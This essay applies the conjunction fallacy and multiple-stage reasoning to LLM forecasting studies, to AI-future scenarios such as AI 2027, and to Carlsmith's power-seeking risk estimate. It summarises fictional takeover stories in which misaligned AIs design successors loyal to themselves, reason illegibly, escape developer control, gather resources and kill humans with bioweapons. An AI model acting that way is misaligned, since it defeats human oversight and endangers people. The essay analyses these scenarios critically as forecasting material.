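| P(A) + P(not A) = 100% | 58% | 52% |
| P(A and B) is within the range that P(A) and P(B) allow | 24% | 23% |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |
| The same multiplication for three events | 30% | 54% |

To avoid counting trivial differences, Paleka and colleagues recorded an inconsistency as a failure only when it was at least as serious as giving two rival parties a combined 110% chance of winning an election.

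The conjunction check accepts a range of answers and the negation check accepts only one, so o1-mini's lower failure rate for conjunctions does not show that it understood them better than negation. If A has a probability of 50% and B has 60%, the probability of both can be anything from 10% to 50%, but the probability of "not A" must be exactly 50%. The conjunction check also counts estimates that are too low as failures, so the 24% failure rate is not the rate of the conjunction fallacy.

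The multiplication checks are closer to what a scenario requires, and they were among the best predictors of accuracy. By the researchers' main measure, failures on the two-event check correlated with forecasting error across models at .92 on the market questions and .71 on the news questions. Most research on people has found only a weak link between consistency and accuracy. However, Paleka and colleagues tested a limited range of models, and part of the correlation arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate.

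Later results have been mixed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models did very well on two checks, one for outcomes that imply each other and one for outcomes that cannot both happen. Both checks compared outcomes of the same event, which may make the logical relations easier to follow than in separate questions.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 gave clearly inconsistent forecasts when asked related questions separately. The model had access to web search, and the questions were published between May and July 2026. Some questions were nested, meaning that one outcome included another. For example, a candidate who wins by at least 5% of the vote also wins by at least 1%, so the larger victory cannot be more probable. The forecasts broke this rule by an average of 1.9 percentage points per pair of neighbouring questions,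 counting correctly ordered pairs as zero.

This is the conjunction rule in another form, but a larger margin of victory adds no cause or motive to the story. GPT-5.1's errors on such questions therefore do not show that it rates scenarios as more likely when they are more detailed. Averaging ten forecasts for each question reduced these errors by 53%, so some of them came from variation between attempts.

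Making forecasts consistent does not necessarily make them accurate. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Changing both to 45% removes the contradiction, but if the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, it also makes the first forecast, which was correct, wrong. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts from GPT-4o mini, the forecasts became more consistent on the rules used to adjust them, but not reliably more accurate.

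Yuan and colleagues instead trained a second model, based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them. This reduced the nesting violations by 83% and improved the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened, by 9.3%. Averaging ten forecasts per question improved the score by 6.6% without any training. When the second model received only the probabilities, its improvement in the Brier score fell to 2.7%, so most of that benefit depended on the evidence behind the forecasts.

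## Detailed stories about AI takeover and AI utopia

The best-known stories about the future of AI contain far more events than the conjunctions in these experiments. Some end with AI systems seizing control and killing everyone, and others end with diseases cured and wealth widespread. Both are conjunctions, so the same standard applies to each. The probability that events will follow the whole story differs from the probability that they will reach its ending by any route, and readers need to know which one an argument supports.

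### What the takeover stories specify

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) tells the story, at times month by month, of a fictional American company called OpenBrain. OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its research, so each system helps to build the next. China steals one of these systems in February 2027. By September, a system called Agent-4 does AI research better than any human, but it is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to give it. A whistleblower leaks the warning signs to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

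The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4, officials come to rely on the successor's advice, and the American and Chinese AIs arrange what looks like a peace treaty. In 2030, the AI built under the treaty kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer kind of AI, which turns out to do what people want.

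Eli Lifland gave probabilities for several parts of this story in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about the scenario. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI better than top human experts at almost every cognitive task.

| Part of the story | Probability |
|---|---|
| AGI arrives by the end of 2027 | About 20% (Kokotajlo's view, according to Lifland) |
| AIs acquire the particular goals described | "Maybe 10% or 20%" (Lifland, from memory) |
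| A misaligned AI kills all humans | Under 50% (Lifland); close to 50% (many of the writers in 2025) |

The goals in the second row include knowledge and influence, which the AIs first pursue as means to other ends and later for their own sake. By the conjunction rule, the race ending as a whole can't be more probable than its least likely part, so its probability is at most 20% by Lifland's figures. Multiplying 20%, 15% and 50% gives 1.5%. That product is very rough, because the figures come from different people and the events are not independent. It also leaves out the theft, the leak, the vote and the treaty.

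The title can suggest more certainty about the date than the writers had. They later added a note that 2027 was their modal (most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later. A year can be the most likely one with a probability of only 15% if the rest is spread thinly over many other years. Lifland thinks the name contributed to readers' focus on 2027, and says some were annoyed to learn it was not the team's median.

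The other prominent takeover story is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An AI called Sable escapes its developer's control, secretly gathers resources and helpers, and eventually causes human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict that AI will take Sable's route but, as their title suggests, they consider extinction close to certain if anyone builds superhuman AI with methods like today's. They are therefore far more confident than Lifland about the outcome, though they claim less than *AI 2027* does about how it would happen.

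### What the hopeful stories specify

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a world in which powerful AI has gone well in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Medicine and biology make a century's progress in a few years, and AI also helps with mental health, poverty, peace and the search for meaningful work. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gives more dates in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He expects systems that produce new insights in 2026, robots that do useful tasks in the real world in 2027, and great abundance in the 2030s. He hedges with words such as "likely" and "may" instead of percentages.

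A future that goes well in all five of Amodei's areas is a conjunction too, though a less obvious one than *AI 2027*, because these essays name few events in sequence. If each area had an 80% chance of going well given success in the earlier ones, the chance of all five going well would be 33%, as in the grain example. Amodei describes what could happen if people avoid the main risks, so a reader who wants the probability of such a future also has to multiply by the chance that they do. Altman likewise makes the good outcome depend on solving the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to do what people really want.

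If AI cured many diseases but did nothing for peace, millions of people would be better off even though Amodei's full picture would be wrong. The fair comparison with "some takeover happens" is therefore "AI makes life much better in some way", which is far more probable than everything in the essay coming true.

The *AI 2027* team also wrote a hopeful scenario, Plan A, released in July 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, calls it "a wish list" and not a prediction. A wish list doesn't need a probability, but someone deciding whether to support the plan needs to estimate how likely it is to work if governments adopt it. Each added requirement can lower that probability, just as each added detail can lower the probability of a forecast.

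### Yudkowsky's warning and Marcus's objection

Yudkowsky warned about detailed stories of the future long before he wrote one. *Burdensome Details* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses the conjunction fallacy to explain how futurists could persuade people with "plausible and detailed future histories". In one of his examples, China refuses to obey a control agreement, an arms race follows, and humanity descends into nanotechnological war. He asks how the storyteller knows that it will be China. Evidence that such a war is possible does not support that detail.

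He advises readers to consider each detail separately and ask how anybody could know it, and to add up "absurdity" instead of averaging it. Each bit of absurdity halves a claim's probability, so a claim with four bits has a probability of 1 in 16. Joining it to a claim with one bit makes five bits, or 1 in 32. This is the multiplication rule for probabilities in logarithmic form. For the sum to be exact, the second claim's bits must be counted assuming the first claim is true.

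Yudkowsky also suggests that the forecasters in Istanbul should have divided their estimate by at least four when they saw the word "and". Dividing by four would have reduced their 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension to 0.12%, just under the other group's 0.14% for the suspension alone. That would have removed the contradiction, but either figure could still have been wrong. He adds that the forecasters might have done better by thinking of various reasons for a suspension, which would have raised the 0.14% estimate.

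The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, used the same research to criticize *AI 2027*. He compared the scenario to the Linda problem, saying that people love vivid stories but are not so good at estimating their probabilities. He welcomed the aim of making people take AI risk seriously, but he thought the argument relied on narrative technique and that a serious analysis would have given a probability for each unlikely step.

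Marcus then supposed that the story needs eight independent conditions and gave each a 5% chance, which he called generous. The product is 0.05⁸, or about 1 in 26 billion, and he concluded that the chance of the story's ending coming true within a decade is "indistinguishable from zero".

That figure depends almost entirely on the 5%. With 50% for each condition, the product would be 0.4%, which is 100 million times as high. The conditions are also not independent. An AI that can do all of a company's programming would make the next research advance more likely, and the plot depends on that link. Choosing a low figure for every step and ignoring the links between them underestimates the scenario's probability, which is the opposite of the mistake Marcus attributes to readers.

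Marcus's calculation also concerns a very specific ending, in which AIs have replaced humans with domesticated human-like creatures by 2035. He writes that if one step comes late, the whole timeline moves back, perhaps by decades. But a delay wouldn't rule out a takeover, and Marcus allows that AGI could arrive within ten years. His figure of 1 in 26 billion doesn't measure how likely a slower takeover is.

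He makes a stronger argument that uses the scenario's own appendix and doesn't require multiplying probabilities. Only one of the forecasters in the appendix was at least 50% confident that AI would outperform the best human programmers by 2027. The dated story requires this and much else, so anyone who gives that step less than 50% must also give the whole story less than 50%. The comparison with the Linda problem is a reasonable hypothesis about readers, but confirming it would require asking them to estimate the probability of the story and the probability of its ending.

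### One future among many

Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that they are "depicting one of many possible futures". Lifland explains that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. For the most important matters, such as misalignment and government involvement, they chose what they thought most likely. They then had to fill in details they knew were individually improbable. The actual future will also include many improbable details, so a story without any would be unrealistic.

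A reader commenting on *Burdensome Details* similarly defends futurists, saying they usually mean that "something like this will happen". *Frankenstein* will never come true as written, but it conveys the danger of reckless experiments better than an abstract warning does. The reader concedes that some people will mistake the fictional details for the claim itself.

Lifland gives a reason not to choose the most likely event at every point. Suppose there is a 3% chance of an astonishing event each month. Over three years, the most likely single history is the one with no such event, at 33%, but it is misleading because the chance of at least one is 67%. A writer who wants a typical future should therefore include one, even though a history in which it happens only in the fifth month has a probability of just 1%.

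The reasoning is sound, and Lifland thinks the team should perhaps have included more surprises. But it leads the writers to aim for a story that is representative of the possible futures, even where this makes it less probable. A well-made scenario can therefore lead readers to make the same mistake as in the Linda problem, even if its writers clearly understand the difference between representative and probable.

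A single sample is also little evidence of how often takeover occurs among the possible futures. If the writers had drawn 100 stories at random from their beliefs, the share that ended in takeover would show how likely they thought it was. They published two endings that share every event up to late 2027. Lifland says they wrote the second partly because they worried that a single ending would make the team look more confident than it was. The two endings show readers that takeover is not inevitable, but neither offers an alternative to the fast timeline.

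### Whether the ending depends on the path

Lifland says the result is "overdetermined" once people defer to misaligned AIs that run everything. The biological weapon is only one way the story could end. In another scenario he mentions, an AI escapes, releases a disease and gives the vaccine only to countries that help it. *AI 2027* compares forecasting the strategy of such systems to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that one can predict the winner without predicting the moves.

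The reply is right about some details of the story and wrong about others. The table sorts them by what a reader should do if they doubt each one.

| Doubtful part of the story | Effect on "this sequence happens" | Effect on "some takeover happens" |
|---|---|---|
| China steals an AI system in February 2027 | Lowers it | Very little |
| The AI kills people with biological weapons | Lowers it | Very little |
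| Superintelligence arrives in 2027 | Lowers it | Mostly changes the date |
| Humans cannot read the AI's reasoning | Lowers it | Lowers it |
| The AI's goals conflict with human survival or control | Lowers it | Lowers it a great deal |

*AI 2027* contains evidence that the path matters before the AIs have control. In the story, OpenBrain's systems switch from reasoning in English to a form that people can't easily read. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that if the first AIs to automate research still reasoned mostly in honest English, people would notice misalignment much more easily, and the story would be more optimistic. The committee's vote also determines which of the two endings follows. Lifland adds that having several evenly matched companies would change how an AI might gain power and would probably leave power less concentrated.

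The chess comparison assumes that humans and the AI are already in conflict. It supports the conclusion that a much more capable AI would win, but not that companies will build such an AI or that it will want something incompatible with what people want. Nearly all the routes require those two conditions, so having many routes does not make them more likely. The writers and their critics disagree mostly about these conditions.

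Takeover and extinction are also separate outcomes. Lifland thinks a misaligned AI might keep humans alive because doing so would take so few resources, for example if it cared about them very slightly. Someone can therefore accept that takeover is likely by many routes and still think the last scene of the race ending is improbable.

The same test applies to hopeful stories. Medicine could improve through new drugs, better trials or gene therapies, so Amodei's general prediction depends little on any one cure, but it depends heavily on powerful AI doing what people want. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* also depends on alignment, and it requires some luck. Lifland says the team tried to write a version that would still end well if alignment took longer than two or three months, but could not find one that seemed realistic. Their difficulty revealed an assumption about the speed of alignment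 that a vaguer account would have hidden, though it doesn't prove that good outcomes are rare, since other writers might imagine political events that the team did not.

### How AI 2027 has fared so far

Another defence of detail is that it exposes mistakes. Kokotajlo and colleagues hoped that definite predictions would let people judge years later who had been right. Lifland has already credited two critics, Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal, with pointing out problems in the team's timelines model, some of which the team corrected.

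Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each number, they compared the actual rate of progress with the rate in the story. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace in early 2026, but the results varied widely:

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test of fixing software problems | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
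| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Gap between the leading American company and its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure of 65% gives equal weight to each category of prediction. Weighting each of the 15 predictions equally would have given an average of 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, which Lifland and Kokotajlo considered less important. Progress in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the team's 2025 model, but 66% of the pace in the graph they had originally published, which contained an error.

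One grade is low partly because the team started from an overestimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. It made that estimate before METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project team said its estimate of the speedup in late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. Revenue, by contrast, has moved further ahead of the story since the grading, according to a grader's comment on the blog Second Thoughts.

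Most of the qualitative predictions also came true. As predicted, AI agents appeared but were unreliable, and few people outside programming used them regularly. But some of the predictions were easy to get right. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that their description of how companies train AI systems was already true when they published it.

They were grading their own work, so outside assessments are useful. An early one, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), was published when only 13% of the time until the story's fully self-improving AI had passed. A critic made rival forecasts in *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), including that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027. Comparing the two sets of predictions in 2028 will be more informative than grading either alone.

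A story that predicts AI progress too early may still be more accurate than competing forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts also underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason not to dismiss *AI 2027* for predicting faster progress than has occurred. It also gives some support to the timelines in the hopeful stories, though not to their claims about health and wealth.

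The team's expectations have moved both later and earlier. At 65% of the original pace, the rapid improvement that the story places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Later in the year, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines.

### Why matching details do not make the whole story probable

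Taken literally, the dated story has already failed, because it got the test score and the gap between companies wrong. The graders are assessing the broader claim that events are taking a similar course more slowly. That claim is sensible to assess, but it is more probable than the original story, so its credibility should not carry over to the original.

Even if events so far matched the story perfectly, the remaining steps would be uncertain. The story would be more probable only because the completed steps could no longer fail.

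The early events also fit many other futures. In the following example, the numbers are invented and the early details match exactly.

| Possible future | Probability at first | Chance of the early details | Probability after they occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole story happens | 1% | 100% | 3% |
| Fast progress takes a different course | 39% | 60% | 77% |
| Progress is slower | 60% | 10% | 20% |

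The match triples the probability of the story, but most of the added probability goes to other futures with fast progress, including different takeovers, good outcomes and everything in between. The race and slowdown endings of *AI 2027* share the same events until late 2027, so a match with those events cannot by itself favour either ending. Amodei's and Altman's stories also begin with fast progress, so much of the same evidence supports them.

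A good record could also show that the writers are skilled. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario that correctly predicted export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, among other things, though it also got many things wrong. This is a reason to take his next forecast seriously, but different parts of the story require different knowledge. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they based their forecasts through 2026 largely on extending existing trends, and that what follows is much harder to predict. Predicting revenue and computing power correctly is only weak evidence that they can predict an AI's goals.

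Those goals are also harder to check. A reader commenting on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that the graders could score predictions about benchmarks and revenue, but not claims about whether a model was aligned. Predictions about the events that separate takeover from utopia therefore remain largely untested.

### What readers take from these stories

Lifland has the impression that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" to readers than an abstract argument, but a future can feel more pressing without seeming more probable.

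Experiments show that short warnings about AI can change people's concerns. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about present harms, which worried them more. Headlines have little room for a sequence of events, so these results do not show how added detail affects people. People can also become more concerned about a risk without judging it more probable.

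Researchers could use the two endings of *AI 2027* to test how detailed stories affect people's forecasts. They could ask people for the probability of an AI takeover and of a very good outcome, then give some the race ending, others the slowdown ending, and others only a summary of the evidence about AI progress. Asking for both probabilities again would show how much each ending changed their estimates. If imagining a future makes it seem more likely, as Carroll found with the 1976 election, each ending should raise the estimate for the outcome it describes. People who read both endings might raise both estimates, as Tetlock's experts did with their scenarios.

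## Multiplying the steps of an AI risk argument

The usual way to correct for a story's persuasiveness is to list its steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply. Marcus's calculation for *AI 2027* shows that this achieves little when the estimates are arbitrary. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made a more careful attempt. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) examines the argument that AI systems could take power from humans and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

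He divided the argument into six steps, with 2070 as the deadline. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have come true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make plans to reach objectives, and understand what gaining power would allow them to do: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build such systems: 80%.
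3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He gives reasons for each figure. At the third step, for example, he weighs the difficulty of controlling an AI's objectives against the chance that training could remove most power-seeking and that testing would reveal many of the remaining problems. At the fifth step, he notes that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so damage on that scale would not necessarily lead to humans losing all power.

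### How much the answer can move

Small changes to the probability of each step can together make a large difference to the result. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points and the last to 100% gives a final probability of 13%. Lowering the first five by ten points and leaving the last at 95% gives 1.8%. The highest result is seven times the lowest, yet few people could say with confidence which of these sets of numbers is best.

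Carlsmith tried low and high probabilities for the steps and got results from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. With his original figures, faster AI progress alone could not justify that increase, because even a 100% probability for the first step would raise the product only to 8%.

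Other people's estimates differ far more. Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) collects 12 public reviews that Open Philanthropy requested. The reviewers' overall probabilities range from 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million, to more than 77%, and half are 2% or lower. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters the same questions. The table compares their median answers with the answers of Carlsmith and two of the reviewers, Ben Garfinkel and Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo later led the writing of *AI 2027*.

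| Step | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems are possible | 65% | 30% | 77% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 15% | 75% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 90% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 30% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 98% | 40% |
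| **Product of the steps** | **5%** | **0.4%** | **44%** | **0.2%** |
| **Overall estimate given** | **5%** | **0.4%** | **65%** | **1%** |

Garfinkel is somewhat more sceptical than Carlsmith about five of the six steps, which is enough to make his answer less than a tenth as high. Kokotajlo's overall estimate is well above the product of his probabilities for the six steps. Some of the difference may come from catastrophes that do not follow all six steps, but he also worried that multiplying so many steps gives too low an answer.

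### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky named this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of clearing each one, which made Trump's chance of the nomination about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had cleared four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of clearing the other two, but Yudkowsky's *The multiple stage fallacy* reports that prediction markets gave Trump a 74% chance of the nomination, which he later won.

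*Multiple stage fallacy*, a longer account of the idea, describes three errors that make such products too low:

- People do not assume firmly enough that the earlier steps have happened. Even forecasters who know they should do this find it hard to change their picture of the world as much as they would if they saw the events occur.
- People avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so a long enough list can make almost anything look unlikely.
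- People omit other routes to the outcome. The last of Silver's hurdles was a fight at the party convention, which Trump could avoid by winning enough delegates beforehand.

An invented example shows how much the first error can matter. Suppose a candidate has a 10% chance of being unusually strong. A strong candidate has a 95% chance of clearing each of six hurdles, and any other candidate has a 45% chance. Before the candidate attempts any hurdles, the chance of clearing each one is 50%, and multiplying the six chances gives 1.6%. The true chance of clearing all six is 8%, because a candidate who clears the first few is probably strong and therefore more likely to clear the rest. After four successes, the chance of clearing the last two is 68%.

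The multiplication rule gives the right answer if each estimate is made assuming that the earlier steps have occurred, so the obvious remedy is to make better conditional estimates and keep multiplying. Carlsmith adds that finding a bias in one method does not show that another is better. Someone who estimates the chance of catastrophe directly, for example, may overlook how many things a catastrophe requires.

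Yudkowsky rejects this remedy. In a passage quoted in *Multiple stage fallacy*, he calls multiplying stages "a doomed methodology" and says he has never used it. Yet in *Burdensome Details* he advises adding up the absurdity of each detail, which amounts to multiplying probabilities. The two positions are compatible if the advice applies to the probability of an exact story and the warning to the probability of an outcome. The warning also matters for readers of conjunction fallacy research, who may be too impressed by a long list of requirements.

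The Trump example is weak evidence that multiplying usually gives answers that are too low. Yudkowsky chose it after Trump had unexpectedly succeeded, and the same six hurdles would have produced suitably low probabilities for most of the candidates who lost. Showing a general bias would require comparing many such forecasts with their results.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares applies the criticism to Carlsmith's estimate. He points out that a person who wants to appear reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%. The answer will then be near 1.6% with six steps and near 12.5% with three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between the two.

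Carlsmith also tried a version with three steps, giving them 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is again about 5%, so the number of steps does not seem to have determined his answer. But he already knew the first result and was trying to keep his figures consistent, so this was an easy test to pass. Soares got 77% from three steps and 69% from six, even though he was watching for the fallacy.

In his reply, Carlsmith says that some claims do require many separate things to happen. To estimate the chance that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, a forecaster should multiply the probabilities of the steps. For other claims, a good list of steps shows what connects them. If Trump's skill as a campaigner would get him past every hurdle, the forecaster should estimate the probability that he has that skill, and then allow for the chance that he wins without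 it.

### Whether catastrophe or survival has more requirements

A list of steps can also make survival look unlikely. In an example from Soares, humanity needs three things to survive until 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take alignment seriously and are competent at it. Multiplying their probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares does not endorse these numbers, but uses them to argue that an equally cautious forecaster can reach a 5% or a 77.5% chance of catastrophe by choosing which outcome to divide into steps.

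The two calculations are compatible because they set different kinds of limit. Carlsmith's six steps are enough to produce a catastrophe, but one could also happen without them, for instance if someone deployed a dangerous system by accident. His 5% is therefore a minimum for the probability of catastrophe, as he acknowledges, although he would add only a percentage point or two for other cases of power-seeking AI. The 22.5% is a maximum for the probability of survival only if survival needs all three conditions.

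Carlsmith doubts that survival requires every condition, since a less competent research community might still solve an easy problem, and humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare. If there were a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition failed, the overall chance of survival would rise from 22.5% to 46%. The dispute is therefore about which conditions are necessary, a question that multiplying probabilities cannot settle.

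Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, gives a longer list of things that must go right and puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. A leading organisation must have a workable plan for using AI to prevent disaster and enough time to carry it out. Researchers must foresee every fatal problem early enough to solve it. Managers must be able to tell real solutions from false ones under great pressure, and nobody may leak the technology. He calls ruin disjunctive because failure at any of several points would be enough to cause it.

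Soares anticipates the objection that he is committing the same fallacy in reverse. He agrees that the requirements are related, since a society able to meet one is more likely to meet the others, and that the chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of their separate probabilities. However long the list is, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he has underestimated human competence. But he considers such an underestimate unlikely, citing governments' response to COVID-19. His 90% figure therefore depends mainly on his judgment of human competence, and the length of the list gives a reader who is more optimistic about competence little reason to accept it.

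*Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a fictional dialogue, raises the same objection to a related argument. One speaker claims that safety methods will fail because two dozen things will change once humans can no longer correct an AI. The other asks whether this reasoning resembles the fallacy he has criticised elsewhere.

Critics also point to steps that the case for ruin leaves out. In a comment on Soares's post, the blogger titotal objects that Soares treats an early rogue AI's victory over humanity as nearly certain without listing it as a premise. Titotal also argues, as Lifland does, that a misaligned AI would not necessarily cause extinction. Another reader says the model ignores the possibility that an early accident would prompt a huge effort to prevent a worse one.

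MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) helps explain why Soares's side considers some of these steps so likely. It argues that AI could quickly outperform humans through any one of many advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability. If so, that step is disjunctive, but the whole argument still depends on the other steps.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that listing many alternative routes to an outcome can inflate its estimated probability, just as listing many requirements can shrink it. If ten independent routes each have a 5% chance, the chance of at least one occurring is 40%. A forecaster who gives each route 10%, which may feel like a minor difference, gets 65%.

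### The choice of event

Estimates of "AI risk" often answer different questions. Multiplying only some of Carlsmith's steps shows how much the answer depends on where the argument stops:

| Event by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' medians multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| The systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| Power-seeking AI causes over $1 trillion of damage | 14% | 10% |
| Nearly all humans permanently lose power | 5.4% | 0.5% |
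| Existential catastrophe | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith and the superforecasters almost agree about the chance of very costly damage, but their estimates for the loss of human power differ by a factor of ten. A single estimate of catastrophe would have hidden where they disagree. Even if multiplying the probabilities gives an unreliable result, listing the steps shows people what to argue about. It can also reveal disagreements that are not about prediction. Carlsmith suggests in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) that the last step, to which the superforecasters gave 40% and he gave 95%, is largely a question of ethics.

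Estimates also depend on the dates and definitions used. The same superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply about a 2.4% chance of catastrophe. Their estimate for a catastrophe by 2070 through Carlsmith's six steps was 1%. The higher figure covers 130 more years and includes catastrophes that don't follow those steps.

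### Conditional questions

The Forecasting Research Institute has compared forecasts about AI risk from specialists and superforecasters. Carlsmith notes that in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the two groups still disagreed substantially about the risk of extinction after discussing it. This is only weak evidence that argument cannot bring them to agree, because a participant who commented on Carlsmith's post said that members of one subgroup hardly argued.

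Conditional questions can show what such a disagreement is about. Suppose one person gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 30%. Both then estimate how likely catastrophe would be if AI systems had automated AI research by 2030. If both answer 30%, they disagree mainly about whether AI research will be automated by then. If the first person still says 1%, the two disagree about what would follow from that automation.

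METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of this kind, run with the institute. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters predicted how fast AI would advance and how it would affect society in several hypothetical scenarios. METR wanted to learn how to interpret tests of AI's ability to do AI research, and where experts disagreed most. People answering a conditional question still have to imagine that something has happened, so the difficulty that Yudkowsky describes remains.

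Readers can also misunderstand a conditional answer by ignoring its condition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most members of its expert panel would agree that AGI exists. The definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

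The experts' median year for this agreement is 2050, assuming it comes before 2100. They also think there is a 20% chance that it will not come this century, so their overall probability of agreement by 2050 is about 40% (80% × 50%). Their other conditional probabilities, 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, become about 20% and 60%. The overall probability therefore reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065.

These products are approximate because multiplying the median answers can give a different result from multiplying each person's answers and then taking the median. Suppose three forecasters give AGI before 2100 probabilities of 20%, 80% and 90%. If it arrives by then, they give it a 90%, 50% and 20% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the forecasters' own probabilities for 2050 are 18%, 40% and 18%, with a median of 18%. Asking each panel member directly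 for the probability of AGI by 2050 would avoid this problem, and comparing each direct answer with the product of that person's other two answers would show how consistently they had combined the two judgments.
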